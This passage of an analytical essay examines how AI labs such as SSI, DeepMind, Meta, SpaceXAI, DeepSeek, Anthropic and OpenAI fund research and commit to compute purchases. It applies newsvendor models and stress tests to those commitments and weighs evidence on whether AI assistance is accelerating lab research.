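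If SSI runs short of money, its investors have no sales or users to judge it by, so they have to trust Sutskever or get a look inside, as Nvidia did. SSI can also lose people to richer labs. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and hired Gross after SSI refused.

### Google DeepMind and Meta: a parent company pays

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and supported it through years of heavy losses. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed. The money paid for work with no obvious product, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers later received a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

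Google was slower to turn its research into products. Its researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, the first hugely popular chatbot. After ChatGPT seemed to threaten Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team in April 2023, and the combined lab now builds the Gemini models used throughout Google's products. A parent company's profits can protect research from commercial pressure for a long time, but that protection may end once competitors threaten those profits.

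Google also has to divide its chips between Gemini and other uses. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to outside customers and sells Gemini to businesses. DeepMind and systems such as video recommendation use the other half. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of the total, counting the chips that serve Gemini to cloud customers. Alphabet's managers can change that share, but giving DeepMind more chips leaves fewer to rent to customers.

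Meta's executives have reportedly disagreed about the same choice. In 2025 the company hired Alexandr Wang to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered top researchers very large pay packages. That December, The New York Times reported that Wang had clashed with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Cox and Bosworth wanted the new models to learn from Facebook and Instagram data to improve people's feeds and Meta's advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before working on products.

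Cox and Bosworth had a strong financial case. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, so research that raised it by 1% would bring in $2 billion a year. A frontier model might eventually be worth far more, but nobody can reliably estimate how much. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, and thinks the balance may since have shifted toward frontier AI.

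Some of Meta's own long-term research also lost priority. A parent company that can afford many kinds of research can still decide to concentrate on one. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013 and doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence, left in late 2025 to start a company based on a different approach.

### SpaceXAI: renting chips to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Including part of the nearby Colossus 2, Anthropic got roughly 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. Google later agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). The two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

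In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Musk had once called Anthropic "Misanthropic", but said he had been impressed by its efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

Ludlow (2026) gave a less flattering account in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*. According to people familiar with the matter, SpaceX had planned to train its best models at Colossus 1 and two other sites at once. The other sites were more than 10 miles away, and delays in the connections and aging network equipment made this difficult. The two accounts are compatible, since difficulties at Colossus 1 would have been a good reason to move.

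Such problems are worse for training than for inference. During training, thousands of chips work on the same step and then combine their results, so they all wait for the slowest one. Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips that run at different speeds, according to Tom's Hardware. During inference, a model needs only a small group of chips to answer a customer's request, and the rest of the site hardly affects it. That would make the site more useful to Anthropic, which wanted to serve more customers, than to a lab planning one enormous training run.

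The Information had earlier reported that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was getting only about 11% of its chips' top speed. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for other labs. A lab that reached 33% would get three times as much work out of the same chips, so it could pay more in rent than the chips were worth to SpaceXAI.

The rent was also above the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu consider normal. Anthropic's price works out at about $5.30 and Google's at about $11.50, though the chips differ in age and power. Sean Cray, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge extra because customers needed the chips immediately.

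SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1, which had compute equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s, about half of what the lab had at the end of 2025. But Colossus 2 was growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated its compute at 1.1 million H100 equivalents by August. Even if tenants had been using a third of that, SpaceX would have had more compute for its own AI than before the deal. Google's contract started in October and will have reduced the compute left for SpaceX's own AI.

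The deal may have hurt Grok customers. Around the time of the deal, SpaceXAI gave users of Grok 4.1 Fast less than two weeks' notice that it was shutting the model down. Willison wondered whether the model had been running on Colossus 1. One customer, who had just spent time and money switching to it, vowed never to depend on the company's products again.

SpaceX's immediate financial results were strong. Its AI business had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's full rent for three months would be $3.75 billion, about half of that quarter's AI revenue. Reflection, an open-weight model startup, also agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July (*Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*,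 Axios, 2026).

The arrangement could end quickly. Anthropic's contract runs until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google's contract has a similar clause. SpaceX can therefore take its chips back if it needs them for Grok, and its tenants can leave if they find cheaper ones. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management, asked whether renting out chips would be a permanent business or a "one-off thing".

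Renting out chips also helps the lab's competitors. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), market strategist Cory Johnson says he thinks SpaceX has spare chips because Grok has not impressed customers. If so, renting them out is a sensible way to limit the loss. It would make less sense if SpaceXAI still expected to build superintelligence first, because Anthropic can use the extra capacity to serve customers and free its other chips for research. SpaceX says it has not given up on Grok, and in May it was training the next version at Colossus 2.

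Meta may do the same. In July it was reportedly in talks to rent compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

### DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also ran. In 2024 he told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money soon and that its real problem was American restrictions on advanced chips. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Liang said the company set its API prices only slightly above cost.

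In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that briefly made its app the most downloaded in the United States. DeepSeek did not have enough servers for its new users, and in February it stopped letting API customers add money to their accounts for nearly three weeks. When OpenAI faced a similar rush in March, it took chips from research instead. DeepSeek's decision to stop taking these payments fits Liang's stated lack of interest in revenue, though it may have had fewer chips to move from research.

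The founder's wealth gave DeepSeek a freedom that most startups lack, but it also made the lab's budget depend on the success of a hedge fund and the founder's own interest. DeepSeek also could not use that wealth to buy the chips that export controls kept out of China.

MiniMax and Z.ai instead raised money by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Z.ai earned most of its revenue from projects for Chinese businesses and public bodies, while MiniMax relied more on consumer apps such as Talkie, which lets people chat with AI characters.

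Z.ai and MiniMax were much smaller than the frontier labs, which would spend this money quickly. At their 2025 rates of spending on research compute, Z.ai's share sale would pay for about 18 months and MiniMax's for a little over three years. The money would run out sooner if spending kept growing or if the companies also used it for salaries. They would then have to earn more, sell more shares or cut their research. Because they are listed, they have to publish regular accounts, so shareholders can see how fast they are spending the money.

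### Does revenue help research or distract from it?

Revenue's most obvious benefit is that it buys compute. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues that the reverse also holds. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, while revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. (The last revenue figure must be annualized, because OpenAI's audited revenue for the year was much lower.)

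The steady ratio does not prove that more compute would have brought more revenue. OpenAI also rented more compute because demand was growing and investors expected it to keep growing. SpaceXAI had plenty of compute but far fewer sales. Friar's claim is most plausible at times like March 2025, when OpenAI was visibly turning users away.

Customers can also make a lab less dependent on investors. Anthropic's customers paid for all its compute in the third quarter of 2026, including compute for research, so unlike SSI, it could have kept going for some time if stock market investors had lost interest. But a lab funded by sales depends on its customers instead, and they can leave faster than most investors. A hedge fund manager who owns the lab may be more patient than customers or investors.

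Users' data helps labs, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI's experiment with API requests is good evidence that seeing what people want can matter more than making a model larger. But since 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data unless they agree, and Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict training on customers' data. Labs can still learn from complaints, from what people pay for and from consumers who allow the use of their chats. They can also hire contractors to write realistic tasks, but a lab without customers could do the same.

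Public use exposes failures a lab might never find by itself. Patel pointed out to Sutskever that airplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mainly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong. Sutskever partly agreed. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because the first serious failure might be too large to repair.

Products may distract labs from building better language models, but the effect has been too small for OpenAI and Anthropic to lose their lead. Critics can cite the research OpenAI interrupted for its image generator, the requests for compute it refused, and the 20% of its compute that its safety team was promised but didn't receive. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on customers and also have the leading models. Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI had rich parent companies and huge numbers of chips, but neither had caught up by the middle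 of 2026.

It could be much larger for other approaches. Sutskever told Patel that the success of scaling (training ever larger models on ever more data) had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas". Language models already earn money, so a lab that wants revenue has a strong reason to keep improving them. If they lead to AGI, as Brockman believes, customers are paying labs to do the right research. Otherwise, customers are paying most of the industry to pursue the wrong approach, and a company like SSI is useful even if it probably fails. An investor in SSI should therefore ask what it is trying that OpenAI is not. Sutskever has offered only hints, such as SSI's interest in "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", quoted in The Decoder.

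### The labs that disappeared

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence that selling products is the best strategy, because labs that sold products and failed are easy to forget. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and offered a chatbot called Pi. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Putting research first has failed too. Vicarious started in 2010 to build human-level intelligence and raised money from several famous technology founders. Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million, less than investors had put in.

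Suppose 40 labs sell products early, ten do research first, and every lab has a 10% chance of success. On average, five labs will succeed, and four of them will have sold products early. Someone who studied only the successful labs might conclude that early sales caused their success, even though the strategy made no difference. To compare the strategies fairly, an investor would need to know how many labs tried each one, how much money they had and what happened to all of them.

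The successful labs don't fall neatly into two groups either. OpenAI operated for four and a half years before selling access to GPT-3, and Anthropic for about two years before offering Claude to the public. SSI had gone 29 months without a product by November 2026, which is not unusually long. But OpenAI and Anthropic published research while they had nothing to sell, so outsiders had some way to judge their progress.

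## Judging a commitment to buy computing power years ahead

No matter how a lab raises money, it has to promise much of it to suppliers long before it knows how many customers it will have. If it orders too much compute, it may be unable to pay for it, but if it orders too little, it may lose customers to a rival that ordered more.

### Amodei's caution and OpenAI's reply

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei described both dangers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects faster growth about nine times out of ten, so that it can pay its suppliers even if growth is slow. Amodei also said that some other companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks.

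In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a lab could go bankrupt if the growth it had ordered compute for came one year late. The loss from a delay is larger when the lab expected faster growth. For example, a lab that earns $10 billion a year, needs 60 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue and expects its revenue to grow tenfold would order $60 billion of compute for next year. If the growth came a year late, the lab would still earn $10 billion and would be $50 billion short. If it had expected revenue only to double, it would have ordered $12 billion of compute and been $2 billion short.

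OpenAI answered in an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (described in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI wrote that "scale is now a real differentiator" and that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have seven or eight gigawatts at the end of 2027.

Anthropic had ordered too little computing power to meet demand in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $30 billion in just over three months, and it had to ration customers' usage and rent Colossus 1 from a competitor. By May the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% across the industry, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter cost twice as much as compute under its long-term contracts, the company overpaid by $2.5 billion, or 15% of the quarter's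 revenue. Nobody outside the company knows how much it also lost from customers who left.

OpenAI was right about demand, but its extra compute did not make it a more successful business than Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, well below Anthropic's. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast.

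So in 2026 ordering too little computing power was expensive but survivable. That was partly luck, because Anthropic needed someone else to have spare chips to cover its shortfall. If every lab had ordered as cautiously, there might have been none to rent.

### What the two labs have promised to pay

After reading Anthropic's original filing in October, Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. The $131 billion figure agrees with the amended filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments at the end of September, a total of $131.9 billion.

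Anthropic's October filing gave no total for its computing commitments, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Two Fortune articles published on the same day reached different totals, both too low. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total between $542 billion and $567 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put it at as much as $750 billion. Anthropic then gave a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10.

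Even the official total depends on which contracts it counts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that $213.8 billion of the November 2 figure of $895.4 billion comes from contracts that someone can still terminate or that depend on unmet conditions. Without them, the total is $682 billion. The official figure also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price. Adding those to the official figure brings it to as much as $1.07 trillion.

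The timing of the payments matters more than the total. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
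| Annualized revenue | $68 billion | About $50 billion |
| Compute commitments through 2030 | $452 billion | $750 billion |
| Commitments divided by annualized revenue | 6.7 | 15 |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the planned compute spending OpenAI presented to investors rose by more than 40% between February and July.

### How much to order

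Economists study this kind of decision with the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let p be the revenue from a unit of compute that customers use, c its cost and s the value of a unit that customers don't use. The most profitable order on average is the one for which

chance that demand is no larger than the order = (p − c) / (p − s).

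With a 40% gross margin, a lab earns $1 from compute that costs 60 cents. If spare compute is worthless, the formula gives 0.40 / 1.00, so the lab should order enough to have a 40% chance of covering demand. One more unit would then have a 60% chance of earning 40 cents and a 40% chance of wasting 60 cents, so the expected gain equals the expected loss. If the lab can recover 70% of the cost of spare compute by using it for research or renting it out, s is 42 cents. The formula then gives 0.40 / 0.58, so the lab should order enough to have a 69% chance of covering demand.

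| Gross margin | Spare compute is worthless | Spare compute is worth 40% of its cost | Spare compute is worth 70% of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 53% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| 85% | 85% | 90% | 95% |

The disagreement about Anthropic's gross margin therefore matters a great deal, because PitchBook's estimate of 44% puts Anthropic near the top row and the highest estimates put it in the bottom one. Its purchases of short-term compute are a clue to its margin, because a lab with a 40% margin loses money on any compute that costs over two-thirds more than usual. If Anthropic paid double, either its margin was higher or it was willing to take a loss to keep its customers. Margins can also shrink before the compute arrives. According to Kahn, Anthropic warns in the filing that it may have to cut its prices.

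The difference between 40% and 69% can be large in gigawatts. Suppose a lab thinks demand in two years is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 12 gigawatts. It should order 6 gigawatts if spare compute is worthless and 8.9 if spare compute is worth 70% of its cost.

The newsvendor model maximizes average profit, but it doesn't account for the risk that a bad year bankrupts the company before it can earn that average. In the same example, suppose each gigawatt costs $6 billion a year and earns $10 billion if customers use it. Demand at the 10th percentile is 3 gigawatts, which brings in $30 billion. A lab that had ordered 6 gigawatts would owe $36 billion, so it would need $6 billion of savings for each year demand stayed that low. If it had ordered 8.9 gigawatts, it would need $23.4 billion a year.

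Spare compute may be worth much less when the lab needs the money most. Using it for experiments can be valuable and still bring in no cash that year. Renting out the spare 5.9 gigawatts at 70% of cost would bring in $24.8 billion, enough to close the gap. But if the lab has too few customers because businesses are losing interest in AI, other labs will have spare chips too, and rents will fall.

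A lab that plans for the 10th percentile can order more computing power than it would need in that case. With $20 billion in savings, it can order 6.1 gigawatts, about twice what it would need in weak years, and still survive three of them in a row. More savings or a shorter contract would let it order more.

### The right to cancel or wait

A lab can also reduce its risk by paying for flexibility. Suppose demand next year is equally likely to be 4 or 8 gigawatts, with the same prices as before. A firm order for 8 gigawatts makes $32 billion if demand is high and loses $8 billion if it is low, for an average profit of $12 billion. A firm order for 4 makes $16 billion either way. If the lab orders 4 gigawatts and can add another 4 once it knows the demand, it makes $32 billion or $16 billion, for an average of $24 billion. That average is $8 billion more than the better firm order makes, so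 the right to wait, which economists call a real option, is worth up to $8 billion, or $2 billion for each optional gigawatt, a third of the price of a gigawatt for a year.

Anthropic has some of this flexibility, but not with its largest suppliers. Sean reports that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and must make up the difference if it uses less. Its contract with Microsoft, for at least $44.9 billion, lets it cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic can leave its original SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice.

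Little of the flexibility applies to the coming year. Agreements that someone can terminate or that still depend on unmet conditions make up 24% of the November 2 total, but only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of what falls due in the first 12 months. Many of the conditions concern the suppliers, such as whether they can borrow money, find sites and get permits. If they can't, Anthropic saves the money but may lose compute it needs. SpaceX can also end its contract early, and it would be most likely to do so when chips were scarce.

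### If growth comes a year late

A rough stress test shows whether Anthropic could survive the mistake that Amodei described. It uses these assumptions:

- Anthropic's annualized revenue starts at $67.8 billion in October 2026. If growth is on time, it doubles smoothly every year. If growth is late, it first stays flat for one or two years.
- Cash costs other than compute take 27% of revenue, roughly as in the third quarter.
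- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion for compute in the first year. It pays the other $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 in equal installments, or $117.2 billion a year.
- It orders no more compute, cancels nothing and raises no new money.

The table shows how much cash Anthropic would gain or lose each year, in billions of dollars.

| Year starting in October | Growth on time | One year late | Two years late |
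|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +0.7 | −21.2 | −21.2 |
| 2027 | +25.7 | −45.8 | −67.7 |
| 2028 | +168.5 | +25.7 | −45.8 |
| Largest total shortfall | None | 67.0 | 134.7 |

If growth came a year late, Anthropic would be $67 billion short over two years. It could cover that from the $131.9 billion it had in September and have $65 billion left. A two-year delay would cost slightly more than that $131.9 billion, but Anthropic could probably survive it too, because it also had $14.8 billion of unused credit and raised tens of billions of dollars more in its November share sale.

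This result fits Amodei's account of how Anthropic plans. It doesn't mean he exaggerated the danger, because the test assumes revenue was going to double each year, not grow tenfold. The test also understates the risk in one way, because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered, and each new firm order would increase the shortfall if growth were late. But the real payments probably start lower and rise as suppliers finish more data centers, which would make an early delay easier to survive.

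OpenAI is in a weaker position. According to The Information, it expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027. That is twice the $20 billion it now hopes to raise, and Radar Digital says OpenAI has already cut that target. Those forecasts don't allow for a year of disappointing growth.

### Signs of a bad commitment

**The supplier lends or invests the money that pays for its own product.** In April 2026, according to InterCapital, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon's sales to Anthropic look like evidence of demand for AI, although Amazon supplied part of the money. But its investment covers at most a quarter of the purchases, so Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere.

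Suppliers' loans and guarantees can also spread one company's failure to others. Forlini reports that Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, may provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. According to capefearadvisors, a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders just as its chip sales fell. A director should ask whether the lab would still place the order if the supplier offered no financing.

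**The lab must make fixed payments even if its customers leave.** Many of the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Even if all of that arrived within a year, it would cover only 15% of the compute payments due in the year starting in October.

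**The lab can pay only if AGI arrives by a certain date.** Under the stress test's assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $160 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 to make its payments without using its savings. That is 2.4 times its current rate, and it could plausibly earn that much by selling better versions of its existing products. If OpenAI's $750 billion falls due evenly over the four years from 2027, compute alone will cost it $188 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. Earning enough to cover that would be much harder without a big advance in what AI can do, though it would not necessarily take AGI.

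A forecast can also depend on AGI without mentioning it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's central plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A board can check for this dependence by asking for a second forecast in which AI improves much more slowly. If the lab can't pay its suppliers in that forecast, its survival depends on AI improving by a certain date.

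### Whether the sector is building too much

The best argument that the sector is overbuilding starts with how much its customers would have to spend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed to spend about $1.2 trillion on compute through 2030, roughly ten times their combined annualized revenue. Both may be counting on the same customers. If each orders enough compute to serve most of the market, at least one has ordered too much, even if the market grows as fast as both expect.

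Signs of a surplus had also appeared by early December, when The Information reported on unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. And the labs can't keep increasing their compute at the recent rate for many more years. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, and Epoch AI calculates that once the top labs use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep up that pace only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. That spending would start from about $1 trillion in 2027, so doubling it every year would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

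The best argument on the other side is that demand has been growing faster than supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while customer demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The shortages and higher prices of early 2026 fit these estimates. Many people had warned of overbuilding before then, but the lab that ordered less computing power ran out.

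However, revenue can grow much more slowly than the number of tokens sold. If the number sold grows tenfold in a year while the price of each falls by 80%, revenue only doubles. Customers may also want many more tokens only because the price has fallen so far. Emberson and Sevilla's estimate is therefore better evidence that customers will use the chips than that they will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centers.

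The sector as a whole did not have too much compute in the first half of 2026, but this year's shortage is weak evidence about whether it has ordered too much for 2028 or 2030. The best early warning is the rental price of chips, because it reflects supply and demand across the whole industry. A fall in rents should also change how much a lab orders next. If the share of its cost that a lab could recover by renting out spare compute fell from 70% to 40%, a lab with a 40% margin should order enough for a 53% chance of meeting demand, instead of 69%.

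## Judging whether spending on capability is paying off

The rental price of chips can show whether the industry has bought too many of them, but not whether one lab's research is worth what it costs. Labs spend on long-term capability to get better products, a lasting lead over rivals, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each aim needs its own test, because a lab can succeed at one while failing at another.

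| What the lab is paying for | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Better products | How many months of extra gross profit repay the research? | Rivals take the customers first |
| A lasting lead | How many months pass before someone else sells the same ability? | Price cuts soon after each release |
| Faster research | How much more does capability improve in a year than it did before AI helped? | Progress speeds up only when compute grows faster |

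### The pace of research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on research speed inside a lab comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including data on unreleased models.

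METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though a 30% speed-up or a tripling would not have surprised it. At the low end of that range, a year of research now achieves what used to take almost 16 months, and at the high end, what used to take three years.

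Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that by two-thirds, to twice the old pace.

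A new training method can also speed up progress without any AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

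Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

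The assessment still revealed an estimate that Anthropic had left out of its public report. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A director who is told that a number is below a threshold should therefore ask for the number and its range.

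### Why busy researchers are not enough

Labs have other figures for research speed, but most of them measure effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that researchers are getting more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

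Asking the researchers isn't reliable either. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. An earlier METR experiment found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI in early 2025. METR (2026) thinks AI now speeds them up, but it can't tell by how much from its newer data. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

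Cotra explains how researchers could become ten times as fast while progress only doubled. A model's capability depends on the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. Suppose that each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress doubles only when efficiency improves three times as fast:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

To find more efficient methods, a lab needs both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra experimental compute takes nine (3²) times as much work. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. These are guesses built on a simple model, but they show why a board shouldn't expect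 ten times the progress from researchers who feel ten times as fast.

### Closing the loop

Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which AI agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. Mowshowitz sees this recursive self-improvement as central to the company's plans.

In a video for investors, Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown explained how the plan could make money. According to Willison's transcript, Anthropic looks for "compute multipliers", which are ways to get more from the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that needed 100 units of compute needs only 25. Multipliers multiply together, so two fourfold ones give a factor of 16. Brown expects Claude to discover them "entirely by itself", at a growing rate.

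The plan depends on keeping the discoveries from rivals. A fourfold multiplier would make $3 billion of research compute as productive as $12 billion. But if every lab found the same multiplier, Anthropic would have better models without a larger lead, and competition would pass most of the benefit to customers.

AI development also still depends on human researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Brown's best example was that Mythos got Claude running on a new brand of chip in three days, with almost no human help, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. That saved a lot of work, but the task had a clear goal, and choosing which experiments to run is much harder to grade.

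Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, another Anthropic cofounder, saw a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even on that estimate, there could be almost a 40% chance that no model will have done so by then, when Anthropic will still have two years of compute payments left to make, through 2030.

### OpenAI's two dates

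In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When the first date came, it published figures on how its researchers were using AI. One chart, which Willison describes, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000 a year. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday.

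However, the goal was about how good the assistant would be. An intern can take a question from a supervisor, run experiments and report the results, though the supervisor expects to correct some mistakes. OpenAI's researchers would probably not spend $600 a day on agents that couldn't do at least some of this. But spending also rises when researchers start many agents and throw away most of the results. OpenAI plausibly met its first goal, but these figures don't prove it.

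A better test would give the same small research projects to interns and to the AI, then have supervisors grade the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI could still set such a test for March 2028. An automated researcher should be able to choose a promising question and finish the project without a person rescuing it. Neither spending nor hours of agent work measures that ability.

### How long a lead earns money

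Rivals seem to match a new ability within about a year. In hacking skill, for example, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought in June that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

A lead over competitors can be brief. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, largely because of its business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models lost ground in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

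Anthropic's commercial lead lasted longer than its technical one. Its revenue kept growing in the same quarter and stayed above OpenAI's. Businesses that have built a model into their work don't all switch as soon as a better one appears. But they expect to pay less, and Anthropic cut prices when it released new models. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open models also tends to push prices below what AI is worth to customers. An ability can therefore remain useful long after it stops earning much for the lab that developed it.

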